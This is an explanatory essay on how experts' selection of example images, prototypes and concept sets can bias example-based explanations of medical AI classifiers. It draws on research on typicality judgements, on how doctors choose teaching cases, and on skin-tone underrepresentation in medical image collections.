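# How experts' choice of examples can bias example-based explanations of AI models

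## What are example-based explanations, and where do experts choose the examples?

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model, or one of its outputs, by showing people examples of data. Suppose a classifier receives a close-up photograph of a mole and returns a probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The screen shows the probability beside four photographs captioned "typical melanomas", which a dermatologist picked from a hospital archive before the system went into use.

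Someone reading that screen sees the four pictures but not the rest of the archive, so they cannot tell which cases the dermatologist left out, or what rule or habit (the selection rule) guided the choice. The pictures might show the most common type of melanoma, or they might be the most dramatic, the best lit, or all on pale skin. Experts' selection rules may err in a consistent direction, and that error may affect both the explanation and what people believe about the model.

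The case is invented, but it resembles a real study. In *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision*, Correia, Bissoto and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate melanomas from ordinary moles. A person who was not a doctor supplied 25 image patches per class as valid examples of what the model should learn. This person followed simple heuristics, keeping patches from inside the lesion or its border and discarding those that included dark corners or bare skin. Correia and colleagues left supervision by a medical expert to future work.

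### The main kinds

An exemplar is any single example that a user sees as part of an explanation. A prototype is an exemplar that stands for a class or a cluster of cases. A dermatologist can pick prototypes by eye, or an algorithm can select them. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes several ways to find prototypes, including clustering the data and taking the real case at the centre of each cluster. A criticism is an exemplar that the prototypes represent badly, such as a pale melanoma when the prototypes are four dark ones. One method finds both prototypes and criticisms by measuring how much the distribution of the chosen cases differs from that of the whole dataset. According to Francesca Pratesi's reference entry *Prototypes*, this method takes prototypes from dense regions of the data and criticisms from regions that the prototypes explain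 poorly.

Explanations based on similar past cases are narrower, showing only which earlier cases resemble the current one. Software turns every image in a collection into a list of numbers and retrieves the images whose numbers are closest to those of the current image. The collection that supplies the exemplars is called the reference pool. Dermatologists have had such tools for years, and *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* describes how they progressed from matching text annotations to comparing colours and shapes, and then to comparing features extracted by neural networks.

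*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, distinguishes between similar and typical examples, which are easy to confuse. A similar example shares features with the new case but may have a different prediction, while a typical example has the same prediction but may have different features. A patient with a small pale melanoma could therefore be shown four large dark ones as "typical" examples, even though they look nothing like hers.

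Influential training examples are the cases whose removal from the training data would most change the model or its output. Retraining the model once for each missing case takes too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the effect. Influence functions, the best-known method, use gradients to estimate how the model's error on the case being explained would change if one training case were given slightly more weight in training. An influential case need not resemble the case being explained. Poché and colleagues point out that training cases the model fits badly get extra influence, so outliers can dominate the list of influential examples.

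The last kind is a set of examples that defines a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's zebra output. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls the two sets of pictures together a probe dataset.

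TCAV explains a network using concepts defined by example pictures. When a user reads that the network is sensitive to "stripes", "stripes" means whatever the chosen pictures had in common. The pictures need not come from the training data, and Kim and colleagues got results from as few as 30 that they had found with a search engine.

### When the examples do the predicting

A prototype-based model computes its prediction from similarity to stored prototypes. ProtoPNet, the design behind much of the medical work, divides an image into patches and measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype in the network's internal representation. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, then adds up the weighted scores for each class. Because a comparison such as "this border resembles that melanoma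 border" is a step in the calculation, changing the prototypes may change the diagnosis.

A post-hoc explanation is made after the model is finished and doesn't change its predictions. The four melanomas in the opening case are a post-hoc explanation. If the hospital swapped them for four others, every probability would stay the same, and only the user's impression of the classifier would change.

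Readers cannot tell from the word "prototype" which of these a system offers. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, analysed 101 papers that use prototypes in medical imaging. Some methods discard the prototypes after training, and others keep them but never show them to anyone. Only 26 papers give explicit explanations using whole cases or parts of images, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Le and colleagues also caution that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than an ordinary linear classifier.

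### Where an expert's judgment enters

Experts influence which examples are available well before anyone asks them for a "typical" case, because they help build the reference pool. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, assembled an archive of 20,491 pigmented skin lesions with known pathology, from 3,415 patients whom they describe as Caucasian. A retrieval program that searches this archive can return only the lesions in it, however it ranks them.

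Next, experts pick the exemplars, as in the opening case. In a post-hoc display, this choice affects only which pictures are shown. Correia and colleagues built the choice into training by adding a term to the objective that favors prototypes that resemble the patches their volunteer had chosen, so the volunteer's preferences became part of the classifier.

Experts can also prune a model by inspecting the prototypes it has learned and removing some. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, built a tool that lets clinicians and other domain experts do this in seconds, without retraining. They tried it themselves on a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, ten of which they judged to be either not focused on the lesion or duplicates of another prototype. They removed nine, but the tool reported that removing the tenth would significantly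 reduce performance. Removing a prototype also shifts weight onto those that remain, so pruning changes the model as well as the prototypes it displays. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) proposes a gentler approach, in which clinicians would name and describe each learned prototype, then amend the explanations in daily use.

Experts influence the examples less conspicuously when they mark image regions, because they don't pick any exemplars. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) found that their first mammography model had high validation accuracy but relied on parts of the image with no medical relevance. A radiologist then marked the edge of the mass on 30 images, and the training procedure penalised any prototype that responded outside the marked area. The radiologist thereby decided which parts of a case could become prototypes.

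Finally, experts assemble the examples that define concepts. For *SkinCon* (2023), a dataset of skin-disease images, two dermatologists with five and six years' experience chose 48 clinical terms before they looked at the images. Their task was to cover the most common shapes, sizes, colours and textures, so the list leaves out rarer signs by design. One of them then labelled the images alone, so the examples of every concept depend on one person's judgement. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) combines this material with other clinicians' annotations and text in a collection five times as large. The collection draws on more clinicians, but it maps their observations onto SkinCon's terms. These decisions matter because concept explanations change with the probe dataset, as Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing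 concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*.

At each of these points, domain experts choose, prune or approve examples, producing a curated set or the material for one.

### What a set of examples can represent

Pictures of "typical melanomas" might be typical of melanoma as it occurs in patients, of the melanomas in the archive or training set, or of the images that the classifier scores as melanoma.

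Published definitions of a prototype differ. The density method above selects prototypes that summarise a dataset, without using a model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) defines prototypes as cases the model predicts well and criticisms as cases it predicts badly. If a classifier regularly misses a common kind of melanoma, an image of that melanoma is a prototype under the first definition and a criticism under the second. Examples retrieved for their similarity to a case can also reflect either the data or the model. Poché and colleagues report that nearest neighbours in the raw input provide information mainly about the data. To learn about the model, one has to measure distance in its internal representation or weight the features by how much the model uses them.

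A set of examples can be faithful to one of the three and misleading about another. Four well-chosen images from the archive of Baldi and colleagues could summarise that archive well and still be a poor guide to melanoma on dark skin. *PIPNet3D* (2024) is a prototype-based model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Two radiologists reviewed its prototypes, and both noticed dilated ventricles (enlarged fluid spaces) in one from the cognitively normal class, which they regarded as a viable sign of Alzheimer's. That prototype is a bad picture of a healthy brain but an accurate picture of what the model had learned. It is also the most useful one in the set, since it suggests that the model's reasoning is wrong. An expert who kept only good examples of normal brains would remove it. Removing it might repair the fault in a prototype-based model, but would only hide the fault in a post-hoc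 display.

*ProtoSSL* (2026) found a milder gap with electrocardiograms. Seven final-year medical students judged whether learned prototypes were good examples of the predicted diagnosis, and models that classified better did not always produce prototypes the students preferred. The paper suggests that training on diagnostic labels may favour patterns that help to classify but that people less consistently see as clear examples.

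Examples can also represent a disease accurately without revealing a flaw in the model. Rahman and colleagues cite a certified melanoma classifier that gave higher scores when the skin had surgical markings, which cut its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared) from 84.1% to 45.8%. Showing four textbook melanomas without markings beside that classifier's output would not reveal this problem.

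### Chance error and systematic bias

Any set of four examples will misrepresent its target somewhat, whoever chooses it. Suppose the diameters of the melanomas in an archive have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The average of four random picks will typically be about 2 millimetres above or below the archive's average (4 divided by the square root of 4). This chance error shrinks as the sample grows, and with a hundred picks it is typically 0.4 millimetres.

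Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction. If the lesions a dermatologist picks tend to be 3 millimetres larger than the archive's average, a hundred of them will still average about 3 millimetres too large. Adding examples does not help if the same selection rule supplies them, or if a second dermatologist who learned from the same textbook picks them. Chance alone could also produce four large lesions, so a single small set seldom shows whether the error is random or systematic. Telling them apart requires repeated choices and a comparison with the archive.

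Whether a consistent tilt counts as an error depends on what the examples are meant to show. A teacher may deliberately pick ideal examples, which are extreme on a dimension that matters to the people who use the category. The tilt becomes a bias only when the caption presents them as typical of melanomas, or of the cases the model labels melanoma. The diameter example is harmless, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises the case of prototypes that come predominantly from a majority group, which may be neither informative nor relatable for people outside it.

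### Why ask experts at all

Without expert guidance, algorithms pick some very bad examples. In the unsupervised version of Correia and colleagues' melanoma model, prototypes were often near the black edges and corners of the photographs, and any dermatologist would immediately reject them.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) listed expert help as an open research problem. They suggested that doctors might prune prototypes, design them, or specify the region where the prototypes should focus. They predicted that this would improve accuracy and interpretability, and perhaps reduce the data a model needs. They wrote that researchers had so far rarely explored this kind of collaboration.

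In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) also say that explanation by example suits clinicians because they often recall prototypical cases when making judgments. They offer this as an observation about practice and do not test it. They would like prototypes to be real patients, so that a doctor can open their records.

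Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) develop the argument further in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, starting from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people classify things by comparing them with a central mental example. They add that doctors diagnose with "illness scripts", mental prototypes of how a disease usually presents. Recognising a resemblance is nearly effortless and faster than weighing a table of feature scores. A prototype should therefore let a user check a prediction quickly, and a mismatch between the model's prototype and the user's own should prompt the user to analyse the case carefully. They concede that the cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings".

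Their argument also depends on where the prototype comes from. Without one, they say, users fall back on a mental image that often rests on biased assumptions, and a prototype corrects this because it is rooted in the model's data. When a dermatologist picks the exemplar, the explanation again depends on someone's mental image. Users may also miss the useful surprise of seeing a prototype that contradicts their expectations, because the expert has probably chosen pictures that look right to other clinicians. This is an inference from their reasoning, not something they measured, but they similarly criticize hand-curated concept sets for assuming perfect domain knowledge and preventing the automatic discovery of spurious concepts that the model uses.

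## What do experts pick when asked for a good example?

A dermatologist asked for a "typical melanoma" needs some idea of what makes one melanoma a better example than another. Psychologists have studied such ideas since the 1970s by asking people how well a robin represents birds or an oak represents trees. Their experiments suggest that experts often mean something other than "average" when they call an example good. None of the experiments involved explaining an AI model, so applying them to example-based explanations is an inference.

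### The average member

On the older view, the best example of a category is the member most like the others. Rosch and Mervis (1975) gave the classic demonstration in *Family Resemblances*, using 20 items from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. A separate group had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the items' attributes, then scored each attribute by how many of the category's 20 items had it. They added up these scores for each item, so items with many widely shared attributes scored highest.

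Ranking the items by this total gave almost the same order as ranking them by how typical people thought they were. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical orders. The two orders were also similar for pictures of individual objects, though less so for lamps (0.69) than for cars (0.94).

An item's central tendency is its average similarity to the rest of its category. If experts chose exemplars by central tendency, their choices would resemble those of an algorithm that takes prototypes from the densest part of a dataset. Even then, the set could mislead people into thinking that the whole category shares features found mainly in its most typical members. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suspected that their own audiences had been misled by thinking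 only of the best examples, because they insisted that all members of a category had many attributes in common even when they couldn't name one that all members shared.

### Ideals

Central tendency is a poor guide to the best examples of a category such as "foods to eat on a diet". The average diet food has a moderate number of calories, but the best example would have none. In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, Barsalou (1985) compared goal-based categories like this one with everyday categories. Central tendency predicted which members people rated as good examples of the everyday categories, but not of the goal-based ones. Closeness to an ideal predicted the ratings in both, as did people's estimates of how often they met an item as a member of the category. A second experiment showed that ideals and central tendency each affect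 the ratings, and that their influence on a single category can change with the context.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*, family-resemblance features matter because many members of a category share them, whereas an ideal matters because it serves a goal, even if hardly any member reaches it.

Melanoma looks like an everyday category because it is a natural kind with visible features. But dermatologists also have a goal: to find melanomas before they spread. For that goal, the ideal example might be a lesion with every warning sign at once, even if few patients have one like it. Psychologists have used trees to test whether experts treat natural categories this way.

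### What tree experts chose

For *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) recruited 20 undergraduates and 24 people from the Chicago area who worked with trees for a living. Everyone rated 48 local species on a seven-point scale for how good an example of "tree" each was, following the instructions that Rosch and Mervis had used.

The researchers then looked for what the ratings depended on. They measured each species' central tendency by its average distance from all the other species. The distances came from a task in which experts sorted cards with the species' names into groups that "go together by nature", then merged and split the groups. A species' weediness score was the number of times an expert put it in a group labelled as weed trees during this task. Weed trees tend to have weak wood, make a mess and sprout where nobody wants them. The researchers took heights from field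 guides and frequencies from the street-tree inventories of two suburbs. Participants also rated how familiar they were with the species.

Several of these measures overlap, so Lynch and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which show how closely two things are related when other factors are held constant. The experts' ratings had a partial correlation of about −0.59 with weediness (weedier trees were rated as worse examples), 0.54 with height and only 0.35 with central tendency. The article's text presents these figures as percentages of variance, but its table lists them as correlations. Squaring them gives roughly 35%, 29% and 12% of the variance left unexplained by the other factors. For the students, familiarity had a partial correlation of 0.88, and no other factor was a reliable predictor.

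Few students had heard of the Amur maple, but they ranked it first of all 48 species, probably because they assumed it was much like the maples they knew. The experts ranked the tree, which grows to about 17 feet, 46th.

The experts rated the white oak, the sugar maple and the bur oak as the best examples. Lynch and colleagues describe the best examples as trees of "extraordinary height", which overstates their results. The ten highest-rated species average about 60 feet, compared with 51 feet for all 48 species and 29 feet for the ten lowest-rated. The two tallest species, the eastern cottonwood and the little-leaf linden, ranked 29th and 22nd, and the cottonwood has one of the highest scores for weediness. The experts preferred fairly tall trees that cause little trouble, and above all they marked down small and troublesome ones. In a curated set meant to show typical trees, even this moderate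 preference would be a systematic bias.

It is less obvious why height matters. Weediness makes work for people who look after trees, but height served no goal that the experts talked about, and they rarely mentioned shade. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height matters because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants. If they are right, an ideal can be any feature that distinguishes a category from similar ones. Dermatologists might then favour the melanomas that look least like ordinary moles, and so leave out the ones that people find hard to tell from moles.

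However, the participants in this study rated trees but didn't have to choose a few to show someone else, which is a different task. A landscaper who gives top marks to three kinds of oak and maple might pick an oak, a pine and a willow to show a beginner.

### How the expert's job changes the answer

The 24 experts did different work. Ten maintained trees in parks, nine were landscapers who decided what to plant, and five were taxonomists in research and education. The partial correlations differ between them:

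| A species was a better example if it was... | Maintenance workers | Landscapers | Taxonomists |
|---|---|---|---|
| less weedy | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| taller | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| closer to the average tree | 0.31 | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

The maintenance workers, who prune trees and remove dead ones, cared mainly about weediness. The landscapers and taxonomists also cared about height, and central tendency hardly affected their ratings.

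When the taxonomists sorted the species by similarity, their groupings correlated 0.97 with the scientific classification, and they made no groups based on practical uses. Surprisingly, they still judged which trees were good examples by height and weediness, even though they knew very well which trees were most like the others. An expert can evidently know the structure of a category in detail without choosing the members most similar to the rest as examples.

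The study had only five taxonomists, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The groups' average ratings correlated between 0.75 and 0.81 with one another, which is more agreement than the table might suggest. Ecologists, whom Lynch and colleagues did not test, disagree more sharply. Lynch and colleagues mention in a note that local ecologists regard the sugar maple, the experts' second-best tree, as a destructive weed. It grows in the shade and kills off native oak woodland by keeping the sun from oak seedlings.

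Culture can have the same effect as occupation. Lynch and colleagues cite work by the anthropologist Scott Atran with the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who know their local birds well. American students considered small perching birds, which were also the most average, to be the "true" birds. The Itzaj chose the wild turkey, which was far from average, because it was beautiful and had tasty meat.

A curated set of examples therefore probably reflects its curator's work. A surgeon who sees melanomas that other doctors have referred may have a different ideal from a dermatologist who screens healthy people, and both would describe their choices as typical. These studies didn't compare medical specialties, so this is a guess based on findings about trees and birds. It would be easy to record who chose the examples in an explanation and what that person's job was.

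### People generalise from average examples

If people accept ideal examples as good ones, they might also treat them as the best guide to the rest of the category. Rein, Goldwater and Markman (2010) tested this in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* with two kinds of category. Some, such as chairs and beer, depend mostly on their members' features. Others, such as predators, gifts and jobs, depend on a role. An animal is a predator because it hunts, whatever it looks like.

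In the first experiment, 46 students read descriptions of an ideal and an average member of each of 24 categories. The ideal predator, for instance, was smart, strong, agile, cunning and camouflaged. The students rated how good an example each member was. In a separate task, they imagined that the member had an unspecified "property X" and estimated how many other members of the category had it.

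For the feature-based categories, the students rated the average members higher as examples and also generalised more from them. For the role-based categories, they rated the ideal members slightly higher as examples (6.9 against 6.6 on an 11-point scale) but generalised more from the average ones (6.1 against 5.2). The two measures differed most for jobs, where the students rated the ideal job a much better example than the average job (6.8 against 5.1) but expected fewer other jobs to share its extra property (4.4 against 6.1).

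Natural categories differ in many ways besides these, so Rein and colleagues ran a second experiment with invented categories, adapting a method of Barsalou's. Sixty-five students learned about two groups of teachers from descriptions of their hobbies. Everyone in one group jogged, some daily, some weekly and some monthly, and most also shared other hobbies unrelated to teaching. Half of the students learned that the joggers taught physical education, and the other half learned that the joggers taught a programming language.

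The label changed which teachers the students considered good examples. Students who thought the group taught physical education preferred daily joggers to monthly ones, while students who thought it taught programming didn't care how often anyone jogged. But the label didn't affect how the students generalised. In both conditions they relied on how many of the group's usual activities a teacher did, and ignored the jogging.

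The students had the background to discount ideal examples when they generalised. They had studied every member of both invented groups, and in the first experiment they had everyday experience of jobs and gifts. Such discounting should limit the harm from an expert's preference for striking melanomas, but a patient who sees four melanomas beside a classifier's output may not have the background to do it.

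The experiments also provide little evidence about how experts generalise, because Property X was deliberately meaningless so that nobody could use background knowledge. Rein and colleagues point out that tree experts who reason about real diseases consider which trees are susceptible and which grow near one another, and ignore how ideal or average a tree is. A dermatologist and a patient may draw quite different conclusions from the same four pictures.

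### One example or several

Choosing example trees to teach a beginner is a different task for a landscaper from rating trees, and Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, studied a task closer to choosing. Twenty-four adults from a university's participant pool imagined that they were astrobiologists training new colleagues to recognise alien species. The members of each species varied smoothly in color, shape and size between two different-looking creatures. Participants saw the members of the species and picked one, two or three to teach with.

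When participants could pick only one example, they most often chose the creature at the midpoint (26.4% of picks). The creatures at the two ends came next with 12.5% each, so together they were nearly as popular as the midpoint. On average, single picks were not reliably closer to the midpoint than random picks would have been. Some people seem to want an average example and others an extreme one, so "choose one good example" may be an unclear instruction.

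When participants could pick two or three examples, their choices shifted toward the ends of the species' range. Two picks were farther apart than a random pair by about 22 percentage points of that range. With three picks, the two most distant were about 34 points farther apart than expected by chance. Participants most often chose the two ends when picking two, and added the middle when picking three.

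Qiu and colleagues also had image-recognition networks choose creatures by several rules. A rule that favoured sets covering the whole species, sometimes combined with a preference for spread, best predicted people's choices. Rules that picked the most average creatures or considered only spread predicted them less well.

The number of examples that fit on a screen may therefore change how an expert chooses them. An expert with room for one melanoma might choose a central case, but with room for four might choose unusual ones to show the variety. Those four could represent the range fairly even if none is typical, because cases from opposite extremes balance each other, as the aliens did. The tree experts' preference for height instead skews a set in one direction. The caption "typical melanomas" would be wrong for either kind of set, balanced or skewed.

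The participants were students, though, and the aliens varied along a single dimension, whose full range they could see at a glance. A dermatologist cannot look over 20,000 lesions before choosing an example, and melanomas vary in many ways.

### How doctors choose teaching cases

Doctors often choose cases to show to other doctors, and their choices give some idea of which cases they would pick for an AI system. At morning report, a hospital meeting, residents (doctors in specialist training) present recent patients. In *Determinants of Case Selection at Morning Report*, Ramratnam, Kelly and Mega (1997) followed ten residents who were free to present any case they liked. Over four weeks, the residents presented 30 of 194 admissions. They preferred cases that they considered rare or unusual, that raised questions of management, or that had remarkable images. The seven most common diagnoses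 made up 44% of admissions, but the residents presented no cases from four of them.

That is a strong selection rule, and it has little to do with how typical a case is. It suits a discussion among colleagues, but the presented cases would be a poor sample of the hospital's patients.

Residents do this partly because of their audience. *Ten Practical Tips for a Successful Presentation at an Infectious Disease Clinical Case Conference* (2025) attributes it to the mistaken belief that common diagnoses will bore experienced doctors, and to the idea that a presentation has to convey something new. Residents interviewed for *Can case-based discussions in a group setting be used to assess residents' clinical skills?* (2021) admitted a tendency to pick "good and exciting" cases, and some said that free choice could lead them to cases where they felt sure of their own knowledge. An expert who picks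 exemplars for colleagues to see has similar motives to avoid cases that seem dull or that the expert is unsure about.

Senior doctors like rare cases too. At the Mayo Clinic's hospital in Phoenix, hospitalists (specialists in the care of hospital patients) decide which new admissions go to the teams that train residents. Roberts, Labonte and colleagues (2014), in *Resident and Hospitalist Perspectives on the "Great Teaching Case"*, asked both groups what made a patient suitable for these teams. On a five-point scale, the hospitalists rated rare diseases 4.9 and the residents rated them 4.8. The residents rated ordinary "bread-and-butter" cases such as pneumonia 4.6, while the hospitalists rated them only 3.7.

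People may not choose the kinds of cases they say are good. Roberts and colleagues checked the records of 1,426 admissions and found that the teaching teams' patients differed little from the rest, except that they were about two and a half years younger. This is weaker evidence against a preference for rare cases than it appears. The researchers compared characteristics such as age, prior cancer visits and the burden of other illnesses, but left out the final diagnoses because different teams might record them differently, so they could not tell whether the rare diseases had gone to the residents. The hospitalists also had to choose from the patients who arrived that day, whereas an expert with an archive can search for the case they want.

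Teachers sometimes do the opposite and prefer cases that are too neat. *Medical education needs typical cases of common diseases* describes how medical school staff adapt real patients' cases for their courses. A real case usually lacks some typical features and has some odd ones, so the staff add the missing features and remove the odd ones. The result is an idealized case that doesn't quite match any real patient. An expert choosing photographs can't add features, but can keep looking until they find a patient with all the typical ones.

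Radiologists have a similar problem with teaching files, the collections of images they keep for training. According to *Electronic teaching files and continuing professional development in radiology* (2006), a case may be added to such a file because it illustrates a teaching point, a diagnostic pitfall or an unexpected outcome. Radiologists also prize "Aunt Minnies", images so distinctive that anyone who has learned the pattern recognises it at once. These are all sensible reasons to keep an image, but they don't include the image being common. If a developer uses a teaching file as the reference pool for an explanation, the examples in the explanation will come from images selected for these reasons.

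An expert can try to correct for this. In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (2025), a neuroradiologist with eight years' experience picked 100 cases from Radiopaedia, an educational website, to test AI models. The neuroradiologist drew on clinical experience to try to match the mix of diseases in routine practice. An expert picking exemplars to explain a model would follow the same procedure. It relies on one person's sense of what is common, and the cases come from a collection that other doctors built for teaching.

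### Whether two experts would choose the same cases

Direct measurements of how often two experts pick the same examples are hard to find, so the nearest evidence comes from related judgments. In *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients* (2024), raters judged how difficult a set of patient cases was. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.53. If experts disagree that much about which cases are hard, they may well disagree about which ones are good examples, though difficulty and typicality are different.

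Published agreement figures can also leave out earlier disagreement. For *Visual cueing and adaptive learning for teaching thyroid eye disease diagnostic assessment* (2026), ten senior ophthalmologists reviewed a teaching set based on 20 cases. Where they objected or disagreed, the developers revised the material and the panel rated it again. The reported scores come from the final round, so they measure how acceptable the panel found the revised set, not how much its members agreed at the start.

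People probably disagree more about borderline cases than clear ones. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed with one another about intermediate items such as bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers.

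If the same is true of dermatologists, two of them will readily agree on a textbook melanoma but argue about a pale, small or irregular one. A hospital that wants reliable examples might ask a panel to vote and keep only the pictures that everyone accepts. The vote would remove individual quirks, such as one doctor's fondness for dramatic lesions. It would also remove most of the borderline melanomas, because a panel is least likely to agree unanimously on those.

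## Which people and cases do expert-made collections leave out?

A panel that keeps only unanimous choices loses borderline cases and may also leave out whole groups of patients. Doctors and editors choose textbook photographs to show what a condition looks like, much as a dermatologist picks examples to accompany a classifier. Several teams have counted the skin tones in medical image collections like these, which offers a way to measure such gaps. They were studying medical teaching and publishing, so applying their counts to AI explanations is an inference.

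### Skin tones in teaching collections

Most of the counts use either the Fitzpatrick scale or the newer Monk scale. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on making skin diagnosis fairer, describes the six Fitzpatrick types, which run from very light skin that always burns (type I) to deeply pigmented skin that never burns (type VI). The scale was meant to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, so it is awkward for grading photographs. The Monk scale has ten tones and grades skin directly by its appearance.

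American medical students often prepare for their second licensing exam with a commercial question bank, UWorld. Cerdeña, Jaswaney and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Skin Phenotype Representation in a Popular Medical Licensing Educational Resource*, used a third scale, with 11 points, to classify the 1,251 images of skin in the bank's 3,537 questions. They reported 12 images of light skin for every image of darker (medium or dark) skin. Their subtotals are inconsistent, since 1,127 light, 47 medium and 47 dark images make 1,221, and a separate breakdown has 118 darker images instead of 94. With 118, the ratio would still be about 10 to 1. The bank illustrated 32 hallmark skin findings, all at least once on light skin, but showed no skin cancer on darker skin.

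In *Analysis of the representation of skin tone diversity amongst medical resources*, Kihumba, Dixon and colleagues (2025) examined 790 images of three autoimmune diseases (dermatomyositis, systemic sclerosis and vasculitis) from a British hospital library's textbooks and electronic resources. One author graded every image on the 10-point Monk skin tone scale. Their reported test statistics imply that about two-thirds of the images showed the two lightest tones. Across textbooks published from 2009 to 2022, the mean tone was 2.3 and did not change significantly, although doctors had been calling for more variety since 2006.

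*Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks* (Nagata, Ohde and Kottner, 2026) reports on 475 relevant images from ten textbooks. The darkest skin shown was the seventh of the ten tones on the Monk scale, and it appeared in only one image. The images covered 48 categories of signs and diseases, 34 of which were shown only on light skin.

Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*. They used the AI model GPT-4o to grade skin as light, medium or dark in 2,025 figures from 14 open-access journals. The model's ratings matched a dermatologist's only weakly (0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to be darker, so the true share of dark skin may be even lower than reported.

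| Collection | Images | Light | Medium | Dark | Tones counted as dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US question bank (Cerdeña and colleagues) | 1,251 | 90.1% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 7 and above on an 11-point scale |
| German nursing textbooks (Nagata and colleagues) | 475 | 92.6% | 7.4% | 0% | The three darkest Monk tones |
| Orthopaedic journals (Goyal and colleagues) | 2,025 | 65.6% | 29.6% | 4.84% | Fitzpatrick types V and VI |

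The rows use different scales and cut-offs, so a gap of a few points between two collections means little.

### Compared with whom?

Whether 4.84% is too low depends on which population the orthopaedic figures should represent. Goyal and colleagues compared it with two groups. In a national survey of American adults, dermatologists graded 12.6% as having dark skin. In a study that deliberately recruited an ethnically diverse group, 44% of participants described their own skin as one of the two darkest types. Dark skin therefore appears in the orthopaedic figures at about two-fifths of the survey's rate and a ninth of the study's. Allowing for sampling error, the true share in the literature could be as high as 5.9%, so dark skin is underrepresented relative to any population where it is more common than that.

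Kihumba and colleagues tested their images against an equal spread across all ten skin tones. No country's population is spread that way, and a textbook that matched British patients would probably fail the test too. Their result shows that the images are mostly of light skin, but not how far the mix of skin tones differs from that of patients with these diseases. The German textbooks give clearer evidence that dark skin is underrepresented. If even 1% of the relevant patients had dark skin, a random sample of 475 pictures would have less than a 1% chance of including none of them.

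The harm from leaving out dark-skinned patients also depends on what the pictures are for. Goyal and colleagues point out that many orthopaedic figures are about bones, alignment or surgical technique, which a reader can follow without judging the skin. The omission does more harm in a set of pictures of infected wounds.

A pool of examples could exactly match the patients the model will be used on, which is the natural group to compare it with, and still serve some of them badly. Melanoma is much more common in light-skinned people, so an archive of 1,000 melanomas that matched those patients might include ten on dark skin. Those ten would have to represent every body site, size and stage. The archive's coverage, the share of cases similar to at least one example, could therefore be high overall but low for dark-skinned patients.

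### How the gaps arise

A patient can appear in a collection only if someone photographs them. Kim and Sivesind (2022), in *Patient Perceptions of Dermatologic Photography*, reviewed 11 studies of how patients feel about being photographed. Most patients approved, but Black and Latinx patients reported more discomfort than others and were more likely to doubt that photographs would improve their care. The review also cites a study in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to receive outpatient treatment for a skin disease. Kim and Sivesind infer that this discomfort leads to fewer photographs of dark skin, but they did not count photographs.

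Their review also points to a gap unrelated to skin tone. In one American survey, only 58% of patients were comfortable with teachers using an anonymous photograph of an intimate part of their body, so collections may have few examples of genital skin diseases.

Where authors work affects which skin tones their figures show. Medium or dark skin appeared in 77.6% of the orthopaedic figures from India, compared with about a third of all the figures. The textbooks that Kihumba and colleagues used for images all came from Britain or the United States. But including more countries would not be enough to close the gap, because dark skin was rarer in the orthopaedic figures from outside the United States (2.8%) than in the American ones (7.0%).

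Experts then decide which pictures are clear enough to use. Kihumba and colleagues suggest that authors and editors may assume that light skin shows disease more clearly, and choose pictures accordingly. This is a conjecture about motives, but part of it has a physical basis. *CAMEO* notes that redness on Fitzpatrick types V and VI often looks purple, brown or grey. A doctor looking for a textbook example of redness could pass over those pictures without thinking about the patient's skin tone.

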